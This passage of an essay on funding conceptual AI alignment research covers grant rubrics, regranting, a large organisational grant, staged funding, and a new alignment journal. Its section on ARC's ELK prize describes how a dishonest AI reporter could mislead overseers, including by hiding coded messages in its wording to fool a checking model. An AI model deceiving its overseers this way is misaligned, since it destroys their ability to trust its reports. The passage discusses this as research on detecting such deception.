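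He had previously helped run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 US counties. Programmes there earned points under a written rubric, such as up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing the apartments they had promised. The rejections his own group received from AI safety funders contained no scores. The group had to stop work for lack of money, so he had a stake in the argument, but a fund could easily check most of his factual claims.

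Green-Lowe was writing about policy and advocacy grants, and his three complaints don't all apply equally well to research. Experience with housing grants wouldn't help anyone judge a definition of a goal. He also complained that most grantmakers think like academic researchers, but that is more useful for judging research. His complaint about feedback applies even more strongly to conceptual work, because a theorist may not know for years whether a concept was useful, while an advocacy group can at least count the officials it has met. His complaint about criteria is only partly right for the ARM Fund, which publishes criteria without weights and leaves each manager to combine them into a single score.

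One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund replied that he doubted any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and that his fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another had once liked the idea of estimating how much each grant would reduce the risk of catastrophe, but had come to think that this is too difficult and that grantmakers mostly have to rely on judgement. A third objection was that applicants would tailor their work to the scoring. For instance, advocates might arrange useless meetings with officials if a fund counted meetings. Green-Lowe answered that a good rubric can also score the quality of the meetings.

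That answer works less well for exploratory research, because whoever writes the rubric has to know in advance what quality looks like. He suggested counting outputs such as papers per dollar. The mathematician could score higher by writing three papers on a definition she had stopped believing in than by spending the year discovering that the definition was wrong. The debate team could earn points for a theorem and two lemmas without changing its plans. Such rubrics would probably harm exploratory proposals more than any others.

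However, Green-Lowe wanted funders to score every proposal but remain free to ignore the result, as long as they wrote down why. ARPA-E does something similar. Its reviewers score proposals against fixed weights, and its directors often overrule them. Goldstein and Kearney could study those decisions only because the agency had kept the scores. If alignment funders also recorded scores and exceptions, they could check after five years whether the exceptions had done better or worse than the rest. They could also give points for things an exploratory applicant can supply, such as a counterexample to a widely used concept.

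### Who the grantmaker knows

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, by Julian Hazell, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. Many of them have to judge applicants partly by reputation. *What's wrong with grantmaking* discusses a list of questions that includes what an applicant's references look like and how strongly former colleagues endorse the applicant. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit with $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give away, was stricter. Its *Grantmaking* explains that it considered only researchers whom trusted experts had nominated, because it lacked the staff to evaluate anyone else.

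References give a grantmaker information that application forms don't. A colleague who has watched the mathematician discard three bad definitions knows whether she does so for good reasons. A newcomer with an equally good idea has nobody to vouch for her judgment. Experts are also more likely to nominate people whose questions they already find sensible, so a nomination can become a test of agenda fit without anyone noticing.

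In a field this small, grantmakers often know the people they fund. Two regrantors who gave money to Lightcone Infrastructure disclosed connections to it. One, Lauren Mangla, gave $50,000 and noted that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. She also said that Lightcone has trouble getting money from the usual funders. ARPA-E handles conflicts of interest by giving the proposal to a different director. A regranting programme could do the same, but for some conceptual topics every qualified person may have a connection to the applicant. Manifund at least publishes the regrantor's name, reasons and disclosures, so outsiders can object.

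Doctoral supervisors have similar power over students. A PhD can provide three to five years of funding, much longer than most alignment grants, and in principle leaves time for two or more risky ideas. But the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety requires a supportive adviser and a technical specification of the research, which an exploratory student may be unable to write. In one discussion, two people guessed how many professors on a list connected to that fellowship would be suitable advisers, without having asked the professors. One, an alignment researcher who knew a little about roughly a dozen of them, guessed that only one or two would happily support a student doing truly exploratory work. The other would have recommended three or four, provided they agreed at the start that the student need not publish.

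### Funding an organisation instead of a proposal

A funder can also give a large sum to an organisation and let its researchers choose their questions. In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun complained that jobs and funding reward AI safety researchers for being unambitious, and he wanted to thank people whose ambitious projects had failed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that it depends on the project. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its theoretical work. But he thought that mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, had probably hurt the field by drawing people away from better research, and that its air of ambition had made the work worse. A funder who lets researchers choose their questions has to accept some of this risk.

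In July 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). The sum is about 80 times what Manifund's regrantors gave away in their latest cycle.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, less than the roughly two months Open Philanthropy had expected to need after receiving a full proposal in its 2025 call. Coefficient Giving committed $108 million outright. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Because these conditions concern growth, Resolution doesn't automatically lose the second payment if a researcher's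 idea fails.

Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up alignment theory, alongside rigorous experiments. It aims either to make alignment progress in which people can be more confident or to find out why alignment is hard, so a well-supported negative result would count as a success, which is what the mathematician needs. Its researchers work across several related areas and don't have to send Coefficient Giving a new proposal for each new idea.

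Researchers at Resolution still have to persuade their managers, who now decide who gets time and computing power. Howard Hughes investigators in biomedicine can redirect their own funding, but a Resolution employee depends on the organisation's priorities. Resolution wants fast feedback, and it values theory partly because theory offers ways to check the results. The debate team would fit in easily. The mathematician might also be welcome, but she could find it hard to justify spending six months on what a word means if her colleagues were proving a theorem a week with AI help.

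A grant of this size also makes a whole portfolio of research depend on one decision. If Coefficient Giving has misjudged Resolution's leaders, the mistake affects all of that research, and Coefficient Giving is for now the only funder, so no other can correct it. The grant does include a small regranting budget for alignment research elsewhere, so some of the money could reach people Resolution would not hire.

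### More money than people to give it away

Large grants may become more common. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that philanthropists had given the field less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026, and that it could soon receive that much every year. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows how much they will give to AI safety.

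The money could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is behind Good Ventures, also have much of their wealth in AI, so a crash could hit the old funders as well as the new ones. Theorists on one-year grants would be among the first affected. Another commenter thought that funding would matter much less after a crash, presumably because AI progress would have slowed.

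New donors might have different preferences. Coefficient Giving says it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to fund, and a second large donor could fund some of them. But if 60 grantmakers distributed $5 billion a year in grants of Manifund's average size, each would have to make about 6,000 grants a year. Just 31 grants the size of Resolution's would distribute the full amount. Unless many more people become grantmakers, new money will tend to go to organisations that can absorb a lot of it at once, and someone who needs $50,000 to work on a definition will have to find a regrantor or an employer.

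## Prizes and seed money for early ideas

Researchers usually need a grant or a job to get paid for working on a half-formed idea. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical alignment research, tried paying for ideas directly. It offered prizes for proposed solutions to a problem it had not solved, and a proposal did not have to work to win.

### The diamond and the camera

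ARC calls the problem eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains it with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and it carries out the actions whose predicted video people rate highest. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the video would look perfect.

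To predict that video correctly, the system presumably has to represent the theft somewhere in its computation. Developers could therefore add a component, called a reporter, that reads this computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on easy cases, where people know the answer.

An honest reporter, which translates what the system has worked out, and a dishonest one, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe, could do equally well in training. Their answers agree whenever people are right. They differ when someone has made the video misleading, and nobody can supply correct answers to train on in those cases.

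### Judging by counterexample

ARC's researchers treat such problems as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" describes a possible world, however unlikely, in which that method would produce a dishonest reporter. The builder then revises the method or starts again.

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), based its contest rules on this game. ARC listed the features of the worlds that had broken every method so far. One feature was that predicting a person's beliefs takes much less computation than translating honestly. An entry that could handle all of the features earned at least $5,000, because the breaker would need a new idea to defeat it. A proposal that ARC had not considered could earn $50,000 if it was promising enough or took a new idea to break.

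Prizes normally need a sponsor who can define success. *Designing Scientific Grants* (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024) gives the example of the Wolfskehl Prize, announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and won by Andrew Wiles in 1997. ARC was able to run a prize that paid for partial progress, even though it could not say what a solution would look like, because it could specify what a proposal had to survive.

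Other rules helped people with unfinished ideas. Entrants could submit a vague idea together with a new counterexample showing why every idea of that kind fails. They could also send a rough outline, and ARC would try to tell them whether it might qualify. One entrant sent two "stub" proposals, which ARC thought its existing counterexamples already covered. The entrant then posted them under *Prizes for ELK proposals* on LessWrong to ask why. The Alignment Project did not give rejected applicants this kind of reason.

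The hypothetical mathematician already works this way, testing her definitions against counterexamples. But ARC had fixed the question in advance. If she had decided that talking about what a model "knows" was confused, she could only have hoped for one of the discretionary prizes, which ARC also offered for clarifying the problem.

### What the entrants sent in

In the first round of its ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Sam Marks won the largest prize, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

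The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize. *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the $50,000 prize. The table lists the main winning ideas and the number of people or teams ARC credited for each.

| Idea | Credited | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that are useful to another AI | 16 | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
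| Penalise reading too many parts of the system's computation | 6 | Predicting what people will believe may take fewer parts than finding the truth |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger systems | 3 | A stronger system may start predicting in an entirely new way |
| Compress the system's internal state before the reporter sees it | 2 | The best compression may itself rely on predicting people's beliefs |
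| Penalise abrupt changes in the answers | 1 | The system's internal state may not change smoothly with the world |
| Alter the system's state and check whether the new answers make sense | 1 | The reporter detects the alteration and plays along |

The last idea came from Abram Demski, one of the agent foundations researchers who left MIRI in 2024.

ARC was impressed by the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and entrants proposed the same ideas more often than it had expected. ARC was willing to pay for repeated ideas, partly because it wanted to help newcomers understand the problem. It also acknowledged that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, a difference it had no time to correct.

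The prizes come to about $1,400 per entry. Karnofsky estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on the contest in total. If that was typical, the contest paid around $56 an hour on average, but about 140 of the 197 entries earned nothing. A contest like this suits people who already have a salary and a few free weekends, because entrants can't rely on the prizes for a living.

Entrants also built on each other's ideas, which made credit hard to assign. In the comments under *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the winner of an earlier prize estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without a comment by Scott Viteri. He suggested giving Viteri 25% of the money, based on the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri adds half the expected value if he joins second and nothing if he joins first, so his share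 is (½ + 0) / 2, or 25%.

### One idea, broken twice

The most popular idea starts from two videos that look identical, although the diamond is still in the vault in one and a thief has taken it in the other. A dishonest reporter gives the same answer for both because a person would, while an honest reporter gives different answers, which therefore contain more information about what the system has worked out. Entrants proposed training a second AI to guess the system's internal state from the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter whenever its answers improved the guess.

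But a reporter could hide information in its wording. "Yes, it is there" could mean one thing and "It is there, yes" another. With ten such choices, it could send any of 1,024 messages while still telling people what they already believed. The second AI would learn the code and the reporter would get its reward. ARC thought a reporter could nearly always do this, so it gave an honourable mention to entries that failed this way.

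Stronger entries limited the reporter to short answers, such as yes or no, and required those answers to be consistent with each other. If it answers that the vault door stayed locked, for example, it can't also answer that someone walked through the door. These limits leave no room for coded wording and make it much harder for the reporter to invent answers to questions that people are unsure about.

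ARC then found a harder counterexample. The reporter could describe a complete and consistent world but use the details that no camera can check as a code. ARC's extreme example of such a detail is what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Entrants could rule out irrelevant questions, but where tampering is possible, some relevant details can't be checked either, including whether anyone has tampered. The reporter could answer even that question in whatever way best suited the code.

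ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could compute such a code efficiently. It still awarded these entries prizes because it had needed a new pessimistic assumption to break the idea.

### What came of the contest

In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that within a year they would make significant progress towards either solving eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) or clearly understanding why it is hard. The Alignment Research Center later published a paper on the "presumption of independence", which roughly means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. The center called this an open problem central to its approach to ELK, but didn't trace the paper to any contest entry.

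The contest's clearest result was teaching people how to do this kind of research. Karnofsky did not think his own proposals were substantive progress, but he understood ARC's report well enough to find fault with it. That training may be worth $274,000 to a small field, though ARC had no comparison group to show how many entrants would have learned the same things without the contest.

### Pursuing a theory without accepting it

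ARC paid for ideas that it could already break. This makes sense under the philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory, which requires good evidence that it holds up, and pursuing it, which requires only good reason to work on it. Fischer (2026) explains in *Scientific Promise* that science needs both because a new theory has nearly always had less testing than its older rivals. If scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new one could ever catch up. Another philosopher, Paul Feyerabend, said it is backwards to ask for a guarantee of performance in advance, because only the research itself can provide one.

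In Fischer's example, Copernicus began promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun before he had a finished theory. He judged that more repairs to the old astronomy were unlikely to make it both simpler and more accurate, and that a deeper change might do better. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) explains that Laudan thought it could be reasonable to work on a theory with serious conceptual problems if it might solve something no other theory could.

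Review forms often fail to separate whether an idea should be accepted from whether it is worth pursuing. Open Philanthropy's reviewers mostly assessed how impressive MIRI's finished results were, which is closer to a question about acceptance. One advisor was more interested in MIRI's struggle to reconcile two notions of good reasoning. That advisor was considering whether the work was worth pursuing, which is what a decision to fund future work mainly depends on.

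Imre Lakatos proposed judging a research programme, a series of theories that share a core idea, by how it develops. A new version makes theoretical progress if it "predicts some novel, hitherto unexpected fact" (quoted in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, 2025), and empirical progress if some of those predictions turn out to be true. A programme degenerates when its supporters only repair it to accommodate unfavourable results.

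Conceptual alignment research seldom predicts observations. The nearest equivalent is probably a revision that someone makes to answer one counterexample and that also answers others, or that reveals a difficulty nobody had noticed. With that adjustment, a reviewer of an unfinished idea could ask:

- What would it do, if it worked, that existing ideas can't?
- What is the cheapest piece of work that could change our minds about it?
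- When it ran into an objection, did the revision achieve anything besides answering that objection?
- How many people are already working on it?

If the plan to reward answers useful to another AI worked, it would favour honest reporters without anyone having to label the hard cases, which is a good reason to pursue it. The easiest next step would be to check whether a reporter could compute the hidden code efficiently, since ARC's last objection depends on that.

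One revision, restricting the reporter to short answers, stops only a trick that someone had already pointed out. Another, requiring consistency, is better because it also makes codes that nobody had described require more computation. But 16 people or teams had that idea independently, and Carnehl and colleagues describe models in which each additional researcher on a crowded problem contributes less. A funder could sensibly pay someone to study how much computation the consistency requirement adds, and turn down another version of the general plan.

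Marks's entry was the only one credited for penalising abrupt changes. He imagined a thief who puts up a screen showing a fake video, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two camera frames. A dishonest reporter would call the first nine attempts thefts but say the diamond was safe on the tenth, although almost nothing had changed in the vault. This unexpected difference between honest and dishonest reporters suggested a new way to tell them apart.

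ARC replied that the system might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding "not" is a small change that greatly alters the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then change abruptly too. ARC considered ways to make the representation smoother but found none that solved the problem, so by Lakatos's test the idea began well and then stalled.

### How long to tolerate a stalled idea

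Lakatos gives funders little help in deciding when to stop funding a research programme. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) notes that he expected every theory to be born in an "ocean of anomalies", thought new programmes might need special protection, and held that their real condition becomes clear only in hindsight. *String Theory and General Methodology* (2009) objects that his rules can justify either giving up or carrying on, since even a very good programme can go through a bad period.

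A funder can use probabilities to estimate roughly how long to support an idea that has not yet produced a clear advance. Let *p* be the chance that the idea is sound and *r* the chance that a sound idea produces a clear advance in any given year. If unsound ideas never produce one, the chance that the idea is sound after *n* years without an advance is *p*(1 − *r*)ⁿ / (*p*(1 − *r*)ⁿ + 1 − *p*). Suppose *p* is 30% and the funder stops when the chance falls below 10%. It would then stop after three years without an advance if *r* is 40%, or after nine if *r* is 15%.

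How long funders should wait for results therefore depends heavily on how quickly good work of this kind usually produces something, and funders of conceptual research hardly know that. They could at least ask applicants to estimate this rate, *r*, at the start. An applicant who says that a sound idea should yield something within two years can't easily ask funders to wait nine.

The counterexample method can lead to premature rejections. ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, so one imaginable failure rules out a proposal, however unlikely. ARC said that such situations might not come up in practice. It avoided rejecting early ideas too quickly by paying for any proposal that needed a new counterexample. A grant reviewer who applied the worst-case standard without that rule would reject nearly every first draft.

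### Two weeks of engineering

For some ideas, a quick experiment is more useful than an argument. In early 2026, AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, opened a call named AICRAFT, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The call was for alignment ideas that would otherwise go untested, perhaps because they didn't suit the applicant's employer or the usual funders.

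AE Studio planned to choose six researchers and give each a team of engineers for two weeks. Each researcher would contribute about four hours and receive $1,000, while the team would do at least 60 hours of work. Promising projects could then get another three months. The application was a 500-word abstract that was supposed to take under ten minutes.

AE Studio justifies its wider programme by arguing that each neglected approach may have only a small chance of mattering, but trying many makes a success far more likely. This is true if the approaches are independent. With a 2% chance each, six attempts give an 11% chance of at least one success, and 50 give 64%. Six attempts are therefore few for this strategy, and two weeks of work may not show which of them has succeeded. AE Studio's website lists no results from the call.

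When someone on LessWrong asked for an example of competitive work, AE Studio said it hesitated to be too concrete because it wanted many types of ideas. This openness might encourage unusual applicants, but it also left them unsure what would be competitive. Applicants did need a testable hypothesis and a statement of what result to look for after two weeks, so neglected ideas qualified only if someone had already developed them enough to test. The mathematician has neither the hypothesis nor the statement, and engineers couldn't help her much anyway.

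### Paying for the work before the proposal

The preparation grants that Trattner and LaRosa propose would start earlier, before a researcher is ready to compete for a full grant. They are partly responding to Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who propose that funders look more closely at researchers' teams and previous work, now that AI makes good applications easy to write. Trattner and LaRosa see the sense in this but ask how researchers can build that record in the first place. They want universities to share the responsibility, because research offices often see ideas that people have set aside for lack of a dataset or partner. They also cite the James Lind Alliance, which brings patients, carers and clinicians together to choose unanswered medical questions, as evidence that people besides established researchers can help decide what is worth studying.

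Their plan to judge these grants by how much uncertainty the work resolves should count only answers that could change what the funder does next. Suppose the mathematician offers to test three definitions on ten hard cases. The test is worth funding if the funder would pay for a full project only when at least two definitions disagree, but if it would refuse her whatever she found, the test would waste its money and her time.

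Existing schemes often don't quite cover what the mathematician needs. UT Austin's *OVPR Incubator Planning Grants* give research teams up to $20,000 and a dedicated programme director to help develop a proposal, but the money is not for pilot research. Separating the proposal from the research works for a laboratory project, but working out what to propose is most of the mathematician's research.

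Pilot grants pay for early research, but those from universities often exclude the researcher's own salary, according to Shafer and Aswani (2026) in *The False Hope of Pilot Grants in a Politicized Era*. Shafer and Aswani have used such grants to hire assistants and build datasets, which led to several publications. A theorist with no university post, however, may need funding only for her own time. They also warn that pilot grants are losing their purpose in the US, because freezes, cuts and fears of political interference have made the larger federal grants meant to follow them much less certain.

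### What staged funding costs

In staged funding, a funder plans the small award and the larger one together. Suppose a funder has $1 million and exploratory projects cost $100,000 each. One in ten is valuable, but reviewers can't tell which from the applications. If the funder pays for ten projects in full, it gets one valuable project on average.

The funder could instead give 30 applicants $10,000 each, look at their early work, and offer each of the best the remaining $90,000. If 80% of the valuable projects and 20% of the others pass this check, about eight continue. The total cost is almost the same, at $1,002,000, but the funder gets 2.4 valuable projects on average.

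Let *a* be the first payment, *b* the second, *p* the share of projects that are valuable, *s* the share of valuable projects that pass the check, and *f* the share of the others that pass. Staging finds more valuable projects for the money when *s*(*a* + *b*) > *a* + *b*(*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). In this example, that would be true even with a poor check that passed 77% of the worthless projects. But if the funder can learn nothing from the early work, *s* equals *f* and the condition cannot hold. The funder would then do better to choose ten projects at random and pay for them in full. A funder considering staging for conceptual research therefore needs someone who can learn something about a project's value from two months of counterexamples.

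Carnehl and colleagues model projects with an intermediate step that the funder can't verify, as is often the case in conceptual work. In their model, the best design has two stages, with a flexible deadline for the first and a firm one for the second. They assume that the funder can at least recognise the finished result, which an alignment funder can't always do.

The other drawback is the time it takes to apply twice. Carnehl and colleagues cite a survey in which astronomers spent an average of 116 hours on an application. If a researcher's time costs $50 an hour, a $10,000 award pays for 200 hours, and a second 116-hour application would use up 58% of them. The 30 applicants would together spend 3,480 hours, about two years of full-time work, competing for eight awards. Some of that effort would improve their ideas, especially if they are theorists, who may work out an argument by writing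 it down. But a funder that has just paid for early work could instead read that work and arrange a call. If this took the applicant eight hours, it would use 4% of the award.

The wait between funding decisions is harder to avoid. The mathematician's $10,000 would cover five weeks of full-time work. If the funder then took two months to decide on further funding, about as long as Open Philanthropy expected to need for small grants, she would wait longer than she had worked. Paying her through the wait would cost about $17,000, more than the first award, so a first stage this short needs the next funding decision within a week or two.

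## The Alignment Journal and the review of written conceptual work

A funder that pays in stages needs someone who can judge the early work. If its own staff can't, it can rely on a journal's reviewers. Funders such as AISI already look at applicants' earlier work, so how journals review papers affects which researchers look fundable. For years, though, conceptual alignment research had no journal of its own. Researchers posted much of it on the Alignment Forum, a website where it got comments instead of formal review.

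### Reviewing forum posts in depth

In February 2021, Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to give Alignment Forum posts the kind of review a good journal provides. Shimi (2021) asked for nominations in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*. Forum members, including Shimi, tended to comment on whatever was close to their own research or write down their own ideas. The three planned to review a wide range of posts, ask authors and readers whether the reviews helped, and eventually write guidelines.

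John Wentworth replied that many posts on the forum were attempts to explore a concept, and that readers had to tolerate missing details in them. Wentworth wanted authors to be able to request a hostile review once they were confident in an idea, and offered five posts for such review. Nearly all of Charlie Steiner's posts were speculative, so Steiner offered only one, which had never received feedback. If review is optional, authors can keep unfinished ideas out of hostile review, but they may also get no help with them.

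Shimi wasn't sure anyone could usefully review a research agenda, since only the underlying research seemed reviewable. Collman thought early review could help, but worried about "excessive selection pressure towards paths that are clear and simply justified".

The group's second review, by Jérémy Perret, was of an agenda anyway. Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* asks how an AI system could learn norms from people whose feedback is unreliable, and whose feedback about that feedback is unreliable too, and so on without end. Demski suggested several ways to stop this regress. Perret found none satisfying, but added that they didn't have to be, because an agenda is meant to set out open problems. He did criticize Demski's main example, learning a language, because language has no single correct usage for a learner to approach. He also noted that the post didn't argue that the problem was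 critical for safety. A grant reviewer could treat an exploratory proposal the same way, by asking whether its questions are clear and worth answering before asking whether the applicant has answers.

A later LessWrong post, *Review AI alignment posts to help figure out how to make a proper AI alignment review*, invited researchers to review alignment posts from 2021, 88 of which had been nominated. In the discussion, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, said a lot of alignment work was conceptually confused, but he didn't expect reviewers to fix this because they would have to reason better than the authors. Another commenter pointed out that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah accepted the point but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much.

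He also predicted that reviewers would repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing instead of giving more useful comments on the details. Academic reviewers can concentrate on details because their field roughly agrees on which problems matter, but alignment researchers have no such agreement. MIRI's reviewers had the same trouble.

### A journal that pays its reviewers

In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced a peer-reviewed journal for foundational work that needs more scrutiny than a blog post gets but is unlikely to be accepted at a machine-learning conference. The Alignment Journal began by inviting selected authors and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its eight senior editors have authority over scholarly decisions. They include Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, so at least one knows agent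 foundations well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is among the journal's backers, so a funder of alignment research is helping to pay for peer review that it could later rely on when deciding what to fund.

In April, Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues set out their plans for the journal in *An Alignment Journal* and explained what they thought was wrong with the alternatives. They said that traditional journals are slow, conservative and often unfamiliar with alignment, and that machine-learning conferences have rushed reviewers and favour short-term capability gains over long-term understanding. In their view, workshops filter work poorly and do little for a researcher's career, while forums are fast but tend to provide deep expert criticism only for the most popular posts.

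The team's main remedy is to pay reviewers. It expects to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and about $3,000 per paper, and compares this with the $50,000 to $200,000 cost of producing a typical research paper in the US. Under one possible scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, double that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. For a standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, the reviewer would earn $600.

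On that scale a standard review of a 50-page paper costs $1,100 before any bonus, so editors would have a reason to favour short papers. The team considers this appropriate, because long papers take longer to read. But someone who has to explain an unfamiliar way of thinking may need more pages than someone proving a theorem in an established framework.

Paying reviewers seems to produce more reviews, though not necessarily better ones. In a trial at a medical journal, reported at the Peer Review Congress, 50% of reviewers who were offered money completed their review, compared with 42% of those who weren't. Reviewers offered money were also about a day faster, and the median editor rating was 75 out of 100 for both groups' reports. The Alignment Journal's extra pay for excellent reviews might improve quality, but the editors who judge the reviews could also come to favour reviewers they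 know.

The journal lists papers publicly once they pass an editor's first check, and researchers can then volunteer to review them. This could help an author whose topic doesn't belong to any field, because the few people interested in it can find the paper themselves. These volunteers may be unusually sympathetic or hostile, so editors still have to choose among them. Outsiders can also use the list to work out which papers the journal reviewed but never published. An applicant whose paper disappears from the list may have to explain that to a funder.

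Reviewers stay anonymous during the discussion, and the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper. One of them writes a "reviewer abstract" of one to three paragraphs, which appears beside the author's own. It covers the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who would benefit from reading the paper. Authors don't have to agree with the reviewer abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't accept the wording.

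### The ODYSSEY pilot

The organisers had already tried some of this at ILIAD, a conference series on alignment research. Proceedings of ILIAD (2025) describes a first issue of nine papers that took more than eight months. The organisers had randomly assigned each author two papers to review, so authors often reviewed work outside their expertise. For the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, they aimed to finish within two months and offered payment.

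Reviewers received $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, and the reviewer who wrote the abstract received another $100. At 2.5 reviews per paper and an average of $300 each, the cost came to about $850 a paper. The organisers reported this figure before they had paid anyone or asked reviewers what they thought of the payments. First reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. This might mean that payment should depend on the whole discussion, or that the conference deadline motivated people more than the money.

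Authors and reviewers argued very little over the abstracts. One of the three samples the organisers published is about another paper by Demski, on updateless decision theory. An agent that follows this theory chooses the overall policy that looks best from its starting point and doesn't reconsider as it learns more. Demski wanted to know when such an agent would trust itself enough not to rewrite its own decision procedure. To answer this, he first had to define a "fair" decision problem, one that penalises a procedure only for the decisions it makes.

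The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, thought this definition was perhaps the more significant contribution. He warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic", because the paper's value lies in clarifying concepts. MIRI's reviewers had mostly looked for difficult proofs, but Herrmann told readers what else the paper offered and which assumptions to examine. The organisers chose this sample abstract to show the format at its best, so others may be less helpful.

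### What an exploratory project could publish

The editors want papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. This can be a theorem or a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". They also ask for more negative results, including attempts at formalisation "that failed for an articulable reason". They decline agendas and position essays without review unless these make a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

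The hypothetical debate team can submit its theorem, its fallback result, or a counterexample to its second lemma. The mathematician's options depend on how far her work has progressed. The table applies the published rules to her project, though the editors might decide some cases differently.

| What she has | Could she publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A suspicion that "goal" is a confused word, and a plan to study it | No | It is an agenda without a strong contribution |
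| A counterexample to an existing definition | Probably | It is a precise argument, and others can check it |
| A list of hard cases for any definition | Doubtful | She would need to argue that these cases settle something |
| A comparison of existing definitions | Perhaps | The journal accepts synthesis but declines shallow surveys |
| A formal definition that failed | Yes, if she can explain why | The editors explicitly want such results |
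| An argument that people should drop the word | Yes, if it is precise | It advances understanding even though it proposes no replacement |
| A working definition and a theorem about it | Yes | It is the journal's central kind of paper |

These rules accommodate failure better than most grant terms do. It was unclear whether AISI would accept a confused concept as a valid reason for stopping a project, but the mathematician could publish the same discovery in the journal if she knew why the concept failed. If she spends four months on a definition that seems wrong and can't yet say what is wrong with it, she has nothing to submit.

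ILIAD's editors were more relaxed. When asked whether they would take a taxonomy of definitions of "agent", they said they would love to see one, and that their test was "Is this worth writing?" They were also willing to have a worthwhile paper reviewed imperfectly if nobody else would review it at all. The Alignment Journal sets a high standard, which is that a paper should be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The paper doesn't have to be novel in the strict sense, so the mathematician could revive an old idea from philosophy.

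The version accepted by the Alignment Journal becomes the permanent record, and the author can't publish the same work elsewhere. This suits a theorem better than a concept that may soon change. The ILIAD proceedings let authors publish the same work elsewhere before or afterwards, and the Alignment Journal will consider a substantially expanded workshop or conference paper. So the mathematician could take an early version to a workshop first, though a workshop paper would probably impress a funder less.

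The speed of review also matters. Suppose she has a one-year grant and applies for renewal in month nine. If review takes two months, she needs a finished paper by month seven. At the pace of ILIAD's first issue, she would need it in the first month. The journal's founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, which would give her until month eight.

### Whether speculative philosophy would get in

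When MacKinlay and Riedel announced the journal, a commenter asked whether it would accept very speculative philosophy, including work that was not yet clear even to its author. The commenter thought most key questions in alignment were of this kind because they concern areas that lack basic concepts or data.

The journal's team replied that it could review a field well only if it had a good editor for it, and that publishing work with less objective standards was risky for a new technical journal. "Even a slight perception of softness could hurt us in the beginning," it wrote. The team thought separate sections for mathematical, empirical and philosophical papers might help but would be hard to get right. It would also consider whether reviewers could improve such work and whether publication would be a credible signal to other researchers. Still, it saw no point in a journal that excluded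 the work that mattered, and it invited people to compile examples of philosophy the journal should accept.

The commenter suggested Eliezer Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of the theory Demski studied. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, the commenter also linked to some more speculative essays as examples of the type of investigation they hoped there would be room for. They conceded that those particular essays probably couldn't go in a journal.

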